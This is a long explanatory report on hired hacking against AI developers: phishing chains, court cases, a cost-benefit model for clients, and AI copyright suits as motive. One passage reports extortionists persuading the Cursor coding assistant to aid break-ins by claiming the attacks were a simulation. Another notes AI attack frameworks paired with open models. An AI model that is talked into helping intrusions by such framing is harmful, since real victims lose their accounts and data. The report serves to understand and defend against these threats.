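# Litigation, corporate rivalry and activism as motives for hired intrusions against AI developers

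## How hired intrusions work and why disputes lead to them

A hired intrusion is a break-in to someone's accounts, devices or premises on behalf of a paying client. The usual target is an email account. Hack-for-hire firms, which are companies or small teams that sell access to other people's accounts, usually do the work. They usually get in by phishing, which means sending a deceptive message that leads the recipient to give up a password or open a malicious file. Since at least the early 2010s, private investigators working for parties to lawsuits and business disputes have bought such break-ins against their clients' opponents. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them), are now involved in several similar disputes.

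Opponents of frontier AI developers have clear motives to hire hackers, because the companies' internal messages bear on lawsuits, investments and public arguments in which those opponents have a great deal at stake. As of early December 2026, however, there is no publicly known case of a litigant, rival, investor or campaigner hiring hackers against such a developer.

Two 2026 incidents involving OpenAI do not appear to be hired intrusions. Federal prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, but the case as reported concerns an insider, not a hired firm. The three researchers in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* got into some OpenAI users' accounts while looking for flaws to report to OpenAI, which pays outsiders for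 finding them.

### From client to hacker

The client is the party to the dispute who stands to benefit, whether or not that party knows the method. One or more intermediaries, such as a law firm, a public affairs firm or a private investigator, connect the client to the hackers. For example, a company in a lawsuit may want to know what its opponent is planning or hiding. It asks its lawyers or its public affairs firm for help, and they hire an investigator, as such firms routinely do for lawful purposes. The investigator searches registers and interviews former employees, but may find little. The investigator can then pay a hacker, often in another country, to get into the opponent's mailbox.

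Real chains are often shorter. In 2022 Reuters reconstructed one that didn't include a law firm. ViSalus, an American seller of diet shakes, was suing distributors who had left for a competitor, Ocean Avenue. Carlo Pacileo, the chief executive's director of security, turned to a private investigator, Nathan Moser, who said he knew an Indian hacker, Sumit Gupta, who could break into email. From about February 2013, Gupta got into the accounts of Ocean Avenue executives and sent back screenshots and passwords. Ocean Avenue sued. ViSalus at first replied that the claims lacked evidence, and later settled on undisclosed terms. Pacileo and Moser both pleaded guilty to computer crimes. US authorities also charged Gupta, but had not caught him when Reuters published its investigation. He had told Reuters in 2020 that he worked for private investigators but had "not done all these attacks". Within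 months of the ViSalus job, he had registered a company, BellTroX, and was advertising to investigators and corporate lawyers.

Money and instructions pass down the chain, and the instructions can be detailed. In *Dark Basin* (2020), Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates surveillance of civil society, traced a vast phishing operation to hackers it linked with high confidence to BellTroX. The hackers impersonated their targets' friends and colleagues, knew who outranked whom in informal networks, and also targeted relatives, including at least one minor child. Some of what they knew would have been hard to learn from public sources, and Citizen Lab concluded that someone had probably told them whom to approach and what each person was likely to open.

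The break-in is seldom sophisticated. A phishing message carries a link, shortened to hide where it goes, to a copy of a familiar login page. The hackers use whatever the victim types there to sign in. They make up for the simple method by trying repeatedly, and Dark Basin sent some of its most valued targets more than a hundred messages each. Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* describes a Russian group that connected an ordinary mail program to the victim's account, which let it keep reading the email until the victim changed the password.

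The hacker passes stolen passwords and documents back up the chain to the customer. Tej Singh Rathore, an Indian hacker, described the handover to undercover reporters for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the global hack-for-hire industry*, thinking they were prospective customers. He often gave the login details to the investigator, who could then read everything directly. For other customers he uploaded the files to a shared database or filmed himself opening messages one by one. His claims about scale are unreliable, because he first spoke of more than 500 hacked accounts, then said that he had hacked only 100 times and had been "blowing my own trumpet". His claim that law firms were often the final clients deserves the same caution. His account of the handover is more believable because Google independently observed Indian firms delivering stolen data to private investigators.

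Each person in the chain usually deals only with the next. Rathore said he did not know who had wanted a British brewer's email, since he dealt only with the investigator. Aviram Azari, an Israeli investigator who managed hacking campaigns for clients for almost five years, pleaded guilty in New York in 2022 but denied knowing the client, according to Grist's *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked* (2026). Nearer the top, paperwork also separates clients from the hacking. The US Department of Justice noted that clients hired Azari for "Projects" that were described as intelligence gathering but were in fact hacking. A lawyer or executive who receives the results can say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody asked how the investigator got them. Commissioning hacking from Britain is a crime, but the Bureau found that British investigators who placed the work in India ran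 little risk of prosecution.

Outsiders have difficulty judging whether a client ordered an intrusion, because guilty and innocent clients alike would be expected to deny it, and a stolen document can help one side even if that side did not order the theft. The question can stay open for a long time, as it has in the hacking of American climate campaigners. Court records allege, as E&E News' *Court papers link Exxon to climate hacking ring for first time* reported, that a target list went from a Washington lobbying firm to an Israeli investigator, Amit Forlit, and from Forlit to Azari. Forlit has pleaded not guilty. ExxonMobil and DCI Group, the public affairs firm named in Forlit's court papers, deny involvement.

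### The evidence that disputes drive the trade

Most of what outsiders know about when people hire hackers comes from the same Reuters investigation. The investigation centers on a list of more than 80,000 emails that Indian hackers sent to 13,000 targets between 2013 and 2020. Two email service providers whose systems the hackers had used supplied the list on condition of anonymity.

Reuters checked the list, which came from unnamed sources. For an earlier story based on a similar hit list, which SBS carried as *A 'digital hit-list' reveals how Indian hackers were hired to spy*, it had compared the entries with emails the targets had received. In 2022 it went further and gave the data to six outside teams: Scylla Intel, a small cyber investigations firm; the defence contractor BAE; the security company Mandiant; and researchers at LinkedIn, Microsoft and Google. Each team compared the data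 with what it already knew of the hackers' techniques, and all six confirmed that the list recorded Indian hack-for-hire activity. Mandiant, Google and LinkedIn looked more closely and tied the emails to three connected companies: BellTroX; Appin, where Gupta had worked before; and CyberRoot, with which he had collaborated. A lawyer for Appin's co-founder, Rajat Khare, denied any wrongdoing. CyberRoot did not respond.

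Reuters then wrote to every address on the list and spoke to more than 250 people. Most said the attempts came before a lawsuit they expected or during one. Reuters identified 35 legal cases since 2013 in which the hackers tried to get documents from one side or another. The list included about 1,000 lawyers. At least 11 separate groups of victims had their emails leaked publicly or used as evidence mid-trial.

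The data have limits, some of which Reuters acknowledged. They do not show who paid, and they do not always show whether a break-in worked or what then happened to the documents. The 250 people interviewed were about 2 per cent of the targets, and those who suspected a courtroom opponent may have been more willing to talk. Lawyers and executives are also often in litigation, so some overlap between hacking and lawsuits would occur by chance, and Reuters gave no comparison group to measure it against.

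Citizen Lab's findings partly answer that last objection using different evidence. The hackers' shortened links were sequential, so its researchers could list almost 28,000 of them, many containing the target's address. The targets were often on only one side of a lawsuit, an advocacy issue or a business deal, which is what one would expect if an opponent were paying for the attacks, whereas chance would hit both sides. However, the two studies cover many of the same hackers, and wider reporting shows other kinds of customer. Google found one cluster of Indian hackers frequently attacking government, healthcare and telecoms bodies in the Gulf. Infobae's *Identifican grupo de ciberdelincuentes que atacan dispositivos Android y copias de seguridad* (2026) reported attacks on journalists, activists and officials in the Middle East and North Africa, and treated them as part of a trend of governments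 outsourcing their spying. Private disputes are therefore a large and well-documented source of business for these firms, but nobody has measured what share of the total they represent.

### Discovery, privilege and leaks

A litigant can lawfully get many of its opponent's documents through discovery, the court-supervised process before many trials in which each side must hand over documents relevant to the case. But discovery takes time, and the opponent's lawyers make the first selection. It also normally excludes privileged communications, the confidential exchanges between a lawyer and a client. These may be the most useful documents, because they can reveal which arguments the lawyers think are weak and how much the client would pay to settle. Stealing the opponent's mailbox gets the documents sooner, unfiltered and with the privileged messages included. In a court filing that Satter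 reported for Reuters, the New York attorney Daniel Feldman accused a British intelligence firm of paying hackers who intercepted his messages with his lawyers during a fight with companies tied to the defunct oil group Yukos. This is one party's allegation, and a jury had found Feldman liable in 2019 for breaching his duties to several of those companies.

An intrusion can be used to read the other side's mail secretly, or to steal documents and pass them to the press, a court or the public, which is known as hack-and-leak. A party can quote a stolen email it finds on a website as anyone else might, but if it produces the email itself, it has to explain where it came from. SC Media's *Hack-and-leak for hire being sold as litigation assistance* summarises a conference talk by Reuters reporters, who found hackers advertising in investigators' forums under the guise of legitimate help with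 litigation. The firms put stolen files on anonymous websites for others to pick up. One victim faced a lawsuit over the contents of leaked emails a month after the leak.

The 2022 investigation gives an example from a $1.5 billion arbitration over Nigerian oil fields. In June 2017 the arbitrators received an email, apparently from a lawyer for the Nigerian government, with attached documents that seemed to wreck the government's own case. The lawyer, Oluwasina Ogungbade, said that hackers had stolen the documents and forged the message. The hit list shows that BellTroX had repeatedly tried to get into his account, and it soon afterwards set up a website with a larger cache of stolen emails. The tribunal admitted the documents over Ogungbade's objections but warned that it might give them little weight. The family suing Nigeria lost in 2020, though Ogungbade believes the documents cost the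 government most of its legal expenses. Reuters could not find out who commissioned the hack. Patrizio Fabbri, for the family, said he had "nothing to do" with it.

### Espionage, ransomware and lawful investigation

AI companies' defences against other intruders do not always fit hired ones. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from US intelligence to counter foreign spies. A foreign state might want model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and let whoever copies them run it. A party to a dispute is more likely to want a few damaging emails before a hearing. Whether an intrusion is private depends on the client rather than the intruder's technical skill, because states hire contractors too. The US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited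 from Italy* describes Xu Zewei, who allegedly stole COVID-19 research at the direction of China's Ministry of State Security. Hack-for-hire firms carry out attacks themselves, whereas makers of commercial spyware, as Google explains, generally sell a tool for the customer to operate.

Ransomware groups get their money from their victims, so they have to make themselves known. Help Net Security's *Suspected ransomware affiliate extradited to US over $500 million in extortion demands* (2026) describes a group that, prosecutors say, stole records from hospitals and schools and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. Hired hackers get their money from a client instead, so it is better for them if the victim never notices the intrusion.

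Hired intrusion is harder to separate from lawful investigation. Opposition research, the gathering of damaging information on an opponent, can be legal or illegal depending on the method. Searching public records is legal, while breaking into an account is not. Much deception falls between the two and involves no hacking, so a company with well-guarded mail servers can still lose secrets to it. *Billionaire's spies caught targeting DWF partner to uncover $570m litigation dispute secrets* (Robbie, 2026) reports that investigators posing as prospective clients wined and dined a partner at the law firm DWF to draw out confidential details of a large commercial dispute.

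Five kinds of dispute give people a reason to seek a frontier developer's private messages: copyright and consumer lawsuits; fights among founders and over control of the company; claims that departing employees took trade secrets (information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect) to a rival; the positions of investors, traders and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls); and activist campaigns. In any of these disputes, the victim could be someone other than the developer. Dark Basin's targets included both oil company executives and people campaigning against an oil company. An AI developer's critics may well be easier to hack than the developer because they have smaller security budgets.

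## What the client stands to gain and to lose

A party to any of these disputes could use an opponent's private messages to learn how the other side plans to fight and on what terms it would settle, to find evidence for court, to give journalists a damaging story, or to put pressure on individuals.

A litigant can profit from knowing an opponent's limits even if nobody else sees the stolen document. Suppose a defendant has decided to pay up to $80 million to end a lawsuit but has offered only $30 million. A claimant who has read that decision can hold out for something near $80 million. In an English fraud case, the claimants hired Black Cube, a private intelligence firm staffed by veterans of Israeli intelligence, to get this kind of information from the defendants' solicitor. According to Mondaq's *Spy Games Backfire*, an operative posed as the representative of an Italian oil company and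 met the solicitor in Amsterdam, once over lunch and once over dinner with alcohol. The secret recordings covered the defendants' strategy, the weaknesses they saw in their own case, and the trouble that asset-freezing orders were causing with their banks. Black Cube used deception rather than hacking, but an intruder could find much the same information in a lawyer's mailbox.

Stolen documents can also serve as evidence if the judges accept them. According to court records, such documents shaped the verdict in several of the lawsuits that Reuters examined. They may help even a party that loses. In the Nigerian oil dispute, the arbitrators barely mentioned the stolen emails in their judgment, but they awarded the winning government only $660,000 of the $3.8 million it had sought in legal costs. Reuters could not confirm that the leak was the reason.

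A press story can embarrass an opponent and also be cited in court filings. In January 2016 climate campaigners met in New York to discuss holding ExxonMobil accountable for climate change. Grist reported that by April two publications had printed details of the agenda, which hackers had stolen, and that ExxonMobil later quoted it in court filings as evidence of a conspiracy against the company. ExxonMobil denies any involvement in or knowledge of hacking.

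Hacking attempts can put pressure on individuals even when they fail. The campaigners received so many suspicious emails that they became wary of writing to one another. According to the US Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison*, victims in the wider set of hacking campaigns that Aviram Azari managed spoke of "psychological assault" and feared for their safety. Whether the clients wanted that effect is unknown.

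### When a commission pays

A client who thought only about money would commission an intrusion when

G > F + qS

Here G is the expected gain from the stolen material, F is the fee, q is the chance that someone traces the intrusion to the client, and S is what the client loses if that happens. In a lawsuit, G is roughly the sum in dispute multiplied by the increase in the client's chance of winning.

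The following figures are illustrative. A company is fighting over $1.5 billion and believes that its opponent's emails would raise its chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, which makes G $1.5 million. The fee is $0.4 million, close to the €357,000 that Daniel Feldman alleges Azari billed the investigations firm Vantage, as Satter reported. Exposure would cost the company $100 million. The commission pays only if 1.5 is greater than 0.4 + 100q, which means the probability of exposure, q, must be below 1.1 per cent.

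In a dispute this large, the fee does little to deter a client, and the main deterrent is the prospect of exposure. An improvement of less than 0.03 percentage points in the chance of winning would cover the fee. If the hackers worked for nothing, the client could accept a 1.5 per cent chance of exposure instead of 1.1 per cent. Doubling the loss on exposure to $200 million would halve the acceptable chance to 0.55 per cent. If the emails raised the chance of winning by a full percentage point, G would be $15 million and the client could accept up to a 14.6 per cent chance of exposure.

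The fee matters far more in a small dispute. If a party to a $1 million dispute pays $20,000 for access to one mailbox, that access must raise its chance of winning by more than two percentage points to be worth the fee, even with no risk of exposure.

No real client could be confident in these numbers. The chance of exposure is especially hard to estimate because the hacking can still come to light after the case ends. Feldman lost in 2019 and went back to court in 2025 over hacking that he says took place between 2016 and 2018. The investor Ofir Levin, who lost an arbitration in Israel, has alleged in a Florida court that his former business partner, Edmund Shamsi, used Indian hackers against him. Shamsi's lawyer called the allegations "ridiculous and completely untrue".

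A client that is exposed may also lose its case. If the company in the example had an even chance of winning $1.5 billion and would lose the claim if exposed, S would be about $750 million, and the commission would no longer be worthwhile at a 0.15 per cent chance of exposure. S is lower for a company already close to collapse, or for an individual with few assets and no public reputation, than for a listed company that answers to regulators and customers.

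### Recorded prices

Most of the known prices come from people who bought or sold the work and later spoke to Reuters. The figure for Azari comes from prosecutors.

| Work | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One mailbox, bought from the Indian firm Appin in 2012 | About $3,000 | Matthias Willenbrink, the German investigator who paid it |
| One mailbox, bought from BellTroX | A few thousand dollars, up to $20,000 for a "priority" target | Chirag Goyal, a former BellTroX executive |
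| Nathan Moser's work for ViSalus, 2013 | $10,000 a month | Reuters |
| All of Azari's projects, November 2014 to September 2019 | More than $4.8 million | US prosecutors |

Willenbrink's client, a businessman in an inheritance dispute, wanted to know who was blackmailing him. Willenbrink said Appin delivered all the target's communications in three days and that he solved the case.

The hackers received little of this money. BellTroX paid some of its staff as little as 25,000 rupees a month, then about $370, so the fee for one priority mailbox could exceed four years of such a worker's pay. Azari received about $1 million a year but had to pay his hacking groups from it. Elaborate deception can cost much more than a hacked mailbox, which gives an investigator with a modest budget a reason to prefer the hacker. Black Cube's retainer in the English fraud case was £1.14 million, and Legal Futures'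 *CA condemns sting that saw solicitor disclose privileged information* lists further fees that depended on results.

### What investigators have lost

Azari's case is the most fully documented public example of what can happen to an intermediary. FBI agents arrested him at John F. Kennedy airport in September 2019. He first pleaded not guilty, but in 2022 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. In November 2023 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 80 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $4,844,968, about as much as his clients had paid him. He had spent four years in custody by then, and by 2025 he had served his sentence and returned to Israel.

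Prosecutors had strong evidence because Azari ran his campaigns in writing. He told the hackers whom to target, including relatives and colleagues, and they sent him proof of each success, as the US Attorney's Office told the court in its *Government's Motion Pursuant to Title 18, United States Code, Section 3771* (2022). The office knew of thousands of potential victims and expected to find thousands more.

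Other investigators have faced different consequences. Moser's conviction ended his investigation business. The Israeli detective Aviram Halevi admitted hiring Appin to hack a Korean businessman during a dispute over the right to distribute Kia cars in Israel, and a Tel Aviv judge ordered him to pay compensation and destroy the stolen data. Amit Forlit, the investigator charged over the hacking of climate campaigners, was extradited from Britain to the United States in April 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial*). He faces up to 45 years in prison and has pleaded not guilty.

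### What clients have lost

Criminal courts have punished clients much less than the people they hired. Prosecutors wrote in a filing that Azari worked for Israeli, European and American companies but named none of them, and they announced no charges against his clients when he was sentenced. One client is publicly known, the German payments company Wirecard, which had already collapsed for other reasons (Dolmetsch, 2023). At ViSalus, the director of security pleaded guilty, and the competitor's lawsuit did not name the chief executive as a defendant.

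Civil courts have done more. An English judge set aside the judgments that RAKIA, the investment authority of the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah, had won against the aviation executive Farhad Azima, finding that RAKIA had obtained them by fraud. According to Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, the judge also awarded Azima £200,000 for distress and £100,000 in exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. The judge ruled by default because RAKIA was not defending the claim. RAKIA's former law firm also paid, as the title of Legal Futures' *Dechert pays £3m to settle businessman’s hacking claim* indicates. Dechert said it had settled "without any admission of liability", according to Solicitors Journal's *Dechert settles UK dispute with Azima*. Losing the judgments was a heavier penalty for RAKIA than the damages, which were small for a dispute on this scale.

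The claimants who hired Black Cube lost something similar in July 2026, when the Court of Appeal in London ruled on their "privilege hunting", the term Males (2026) used in *Salinas Pliego v Astor Asset Management* for trying to get an opponent's confidential and privileged information by dishonest means. The court found a serious abuse of process and cancelled the worldwide orders freezing the defendants' assets, so the defendants may now be able to seek compensation for the harm those orders did. It also upheld a lower court's refusal to let the claimants seek judgment without a full trial. But it let their fraud claim, over shares worth about $415 million, continue, because the claim was strong and striking it out would have been disproportionate. A client who cheats this way in an English court can therefore lose valuable advantages and still win the case.

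Clients who did not know about wrongdoing may lose even less. In *Bourlakova v Anufriev*, a dispute over assets said to exceed $3 billion, the defendants argued that the claimants' communications with their lawyers and investigators were no longer confidential, because the investigators had allegedly obtained privileged material. The judge disagreed, as Howard Kennedy's *Privilege And Evidence Gathering* (2026) explains. The claimants and their solicitors had believed that the work was lawful and the information came from a whistleblower, not from hacking. When they began to worry, they had independent lawyers screen the documents.

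### Investigators who hack without being asked

The condition G > F + qS assumes that the client decides whether to hack, but often the investigator decides. Moser told Reuters that private investigators face great pressure because theirs is "a results-based industry", and that "hacking is the easiest way to get results." An investigator who finds nothing by lawful means may lose the client, while a hacker can often produce something for a few thousand dollars. The investigator can then tell the client that the material came from a confidential source.

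Payment by results makes the temptation stronger. Black Cube stood to receive 4 per cent of whatever the claimants recovered if they used its intelligence. That would have been $12 million on a recovery of $300 million, roughly the difference between the value of the shares and the loan the claimants had received for them. The Court of Appeal remarked that such terms gave the firm a powerful incentive to use unethical methods, and that the claimants must have understood this. Hackers may also make the first approach to investigators. Grist reports that a group emailed Azari suggesting that "we can make some money working together" and invited him to a meeting in India.

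This makes the condition a poorer guide to who will be hacked. A company with too much to lose to order an intrusion itself may still hire an investigator who orders one, and the threat of a $100 million loss would not deter an investigator who will not bear it. The client also has a reason not to ask questions, since *Bourlakova* suggests that a client is protected in court if it honestly believes the investigator's methods are lawful. That protection is limited, because the judge relied on both what the claimants actually believed and the precautions they took. Howard Kennedy, a London law firm, advises clients to supervise investigators and give them clear instructions to stay within the law. A frontier AI developer therefore cannot dismiss the risk just because its opponent is a large and respectable company.

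### Whether AI tools have made hired intrusion cheaper

The recorded prices all predate AI systems that can carry out much of an attack themselves. Such systems could lower F by saving labour and could increase the number of people able to sell break-ins. Good evidence from 2026 shows that intrusion in general has become cheaper, but most of that evidence concerns criminals who work for themselves.

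On 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. These are programs in which AI models find and exploit weaknesses with little human help. Developers built them so that organisations could test their own defences, but attackers now pair them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some, including Artex and Cairn, are free to download, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

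A case Reuters reported in August gives a rough idea of how much labour AI saves hackers. Russian-speaking extortionists who called themselves Aur0ra left a server open to the internet, where the security company Gambit found 28 of their conversations with the AI coding assistant Cursor. They got the assistant to help by pretending their attacks were a simulation. Eyal Sela of Gambit estimated that it "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster". That is one analyst's guess, and Reuters could not establish how much the assistant had contributed to each break-in. If hackers do work 50 per cent faster, a job takes a third less time. If a hired hacker passed on the whole saving, the fee in the $1.5 billion example would fall from $0.4 million to about $0.27 million, and the acceptable chance of exposure would rise only from 1.1 to about 1.2 per cent.

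The tools that the NCSC described also suit extortionists better than hired hackers. They look for exposed systems, weak passwords and careless configuration, whereas hired hackers mostly rely on phishing particular people. The NCSC also said the tools are noisy and easy to detect, although it warned that later versions might be stealthier. Noise does an extortionist little harm, but it could expose a litigant's hacker, so a cheap, noisy tool could both lower F and raise q. In the example, a free tool that added more than 0.4 percentage points to the chance of exposure would leave the client worse off than paying the full fee.

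AI may help hired hackers by writing their phishing messages. Phishing was one of four routes that together accounted for 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual figures, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Tom Lovell, a security manager quoted there, says attackers can now automate more of the process, including writing convincing messages. BellTroX needed an office full of workers to send phishing emails by the thousand, work that a smaller team could now do.

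The number of sellers is harder to judge. Infrawatch, a security company, found 10,848 services running the new frameworks on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of these machines may belong to legitimate testers, and most of the criminals using the frameworks probably have no clients. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising misuse data from Anthropic, reports evidence that AI lets unskilled attackers work at the level of far more capable ones, which would allow more people to offer the service. But Goyal said that in BellTroX's business "genuine work comes only from recommendations", so a new seller would also need a reputation among private investigators, which an AI model cannot supply.

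Extortion may also be drawing hackers away from hired work. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, citing Reuters, reports that when one American company tried to give in to its attackers' demands, the attackers told it to wait because they were too busy. Hackers with more victims than they can handle have little reason to accept a low fee from a litigant.

The technology is still improving. In November the NCSC wrote that the frameworks gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the agency called the latest results "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. If cheap models gain similar abilities, prices for hired intrusion could fall much further than the savings at Aur0ra suggest. That would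 matter little to a company fighting over $1.5 billion, but more to people who could not afford the old prices. At $2,000 a mailbox, the party to the $1 million quarrel would need to gain only 0.2 percentage points, so a break-in could become worthwhile in more of the small disputes around AI developers, such as those with individual employees or critics.

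## Copyright and consumer lawsuits

Authors, news publishers, record companies and film studios are suing AI companies in American courts for copying their work. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), a chart by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows 138 such suits as of 29 August 2026. The central question in most of them is whether a developer may copy protected works without permission to train a model. Developers argue that training is fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges will settle much of that question from the statute and earlier cases. But a great deal of money also depends on whether a company knew it was breaking the law and whether it expected its product to take customers from the people whose work it had copied. The company's private messages bear on both.

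### Statutory damages and what a developer knew

Under the U.S. Code (2025), a copyright owner who wins in an American court can ask for statutory damages instead of proving how much the copying cost. The court sets these damages for each work, normally between $750 and $30,000. It may award up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, which broadly means that the infringer knew it was infringing or ignored an obvious risk that it was.

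A developer that infringed the copyright in 10,000 books would owe at most $300 million if the infringement was not wilful and $1.5 billion if it was. The extra $1.2 billion depends on what the company's staff knew, and their internal messages are usually the best record of that. A stolen document that raised the chance of the maximum award by one percentage point would be worth $12 million to the claimants. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because a court can choose any sum between the limits.

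The table applies the same arithmetic to two real disputes. The Anthropic row uses the number of books in the company's settlement with authors. The New York Times rows use the 6,030,928 articles that the newspaper says OpenAI and Microsoft copied. PPC Land took that figure from OpenAI's court filing.

| Works | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each (wilful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 books (illustration) | $7.5 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
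| 482,460 books, Anthropic | $362 million | $14.5 billion | $72.4 billion |
| 6,030,928 Times articles | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| About 35,400 Times issues | $27 million | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

The number of issues is an estimate based on the Times coming out every day from 1928 to 2024, and it excludes articles that appeared only online. The number matters because the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper issue may be a compilation. The publishers have asked the court to rule that damages are calculated per article. Counting by article instead of by issue changes the total by a factor of about 170, whereas a finding of wilfulness multiplies the ceiling by five. Stolen emails could not settle which count applies, because that depends on how the judge reads the statute.

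### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Three authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from two online collections of pirated works. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic therefore still faced a trial over the downloads, and in August the two sides signed the outline of a settlement.

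Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action covering 482,460 books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). That is about $3,000 a book, four times the usual statutory minimum. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement in July 2026. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), it is the largest recovery in any copyright suit, and several appeals have followed.

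Internal evidence helped make that price possible. The judge approved the deal partly because extensive discovery came before it, and she repeated an earlier finding that each side was "reasonably well informed of the true universe of facts" when it signed. The authors would not normally have learned from discovery how much more Anthropic would have paid to avoid a trial, and the statutory range of $362 million to $72.4 billion was too wide to indicate it. Learning that Anthropic would pay another $100 per book would have been worth $48 million to them. No public report suggests that either side tried to learn such things unlawfully.

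### OpenAI's messages about deleted books

The claimants suing OpenAI know of private messages that could greatly increase their damages, but a judge has ruled that they cannot have them. OpenAI once held two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, made from pirated books downloaded from the online collection Library Genesis (LibGen). It deleted both before the litigation began, citing "non-use", and the claimants wanted its internal messages about the deletion. If staff deleted the data because they thought the company had no right to it, the messages would support a finding of wilfulness. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025) explained that OpenAI also risked severe penalties if the court decided that it had destroyed evidence because it expected to be sued.

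Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, ruled for the claimants twice. In October 2025 she ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the disputed emails and Slack messages because they did not contain legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In November she ordered it to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages too, which she called "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

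Lawyers' messages are normally privileged, but a party can lose the privilege by its own conduct, and Wang found that OpenAI had done so. *Privilege Preserved*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, sets out the reasoning. OpenAI had said that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged, yet it had disclosed one of them. It had also kept changing what it claimed as privileged, and by denying wilful infringement it had made its own state of mind an issue in the case.

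Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, set the November order aside in February 2026. He held that "non-use" was not legal advice, so OpenAI had not disclosed anything privileged by mentioning it. He found its later descriptions "inartful" but not a deliberate manoeuvre. He also held that OpenAI had not relied on its lawyers' advice merely by denying wilfulness, which the claimants have to prove. In return, OpenAI told the court it would offer no evidence at trial about its state of mind and would defend itself on other grounds, such as fair use. Both judges found that the claimants had not shown that the messages furthered or concealed a crime, which would also have ended the privilege.

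The judge has denied the claimants access to these messages, so a stolen copy would be of little use to them in court. It could still do OpenAI a lot of damage if used in settlement talks or leaked anonymously, provided the messages are as Wang described them.

### Where the main suits stand

The New York Times brought the biggest pending case, against OpenAI and Microsoft, in December 2023, and other news publishers have since joined it. On 4 September 2026 the publishers and both defendants asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling on some or all of the issues without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that he would probably decide within months whether the case, or parts of it, should go to trial in 2027. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were still waiting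 in November for a ruling.

OpenAI relies on the Anthropic ruling and on a 2025 decision in favour of Meta. The Times replies that the authors in those cases did not show that AI output competed with their books, and that rulings by California trial courts do not bind a judge in New York. The Trump administration supports OpenAI. *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, quotes court papers in which the Justice Department argued that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". A Times spokesperson responded that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" for what they use. The Wikimedia Foundation supports neither party. According to Rijo, it thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

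Book authors have a parallel case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties finished their written arguments in November 2026, and the court has not yet scheduled a hearing, according to The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). In the Meta case, the judge remarked that the evidence was thin, and Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, blames the result on poor lawyering on the authors' side. A trial on other issues in that case is still to come.

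Developers suffered a setback in September 2026, in what seems to be the first federal appeals court ruling on AI training. The Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had no fair use defence for training a legal research tool on summaries written by Thomson Reuters, according to The Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026). The ruling does not bind the New York court, and ROSS set out to compete directly with the company whose work it copied. But it suggests that evidence of competition could matter a great deal, and internal messages have been most prominent on that issue in the Times case.

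The court unsealed many of those messages in September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive, period", according to The Indian Express' *‘Largest theft of labour’*. In a 2023 memo, Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, said that people might come to see AI training as "the largest theft of labor in human history", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*. Microsoft's figures showed that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83 to 93 per cent less often than users of its search engine.

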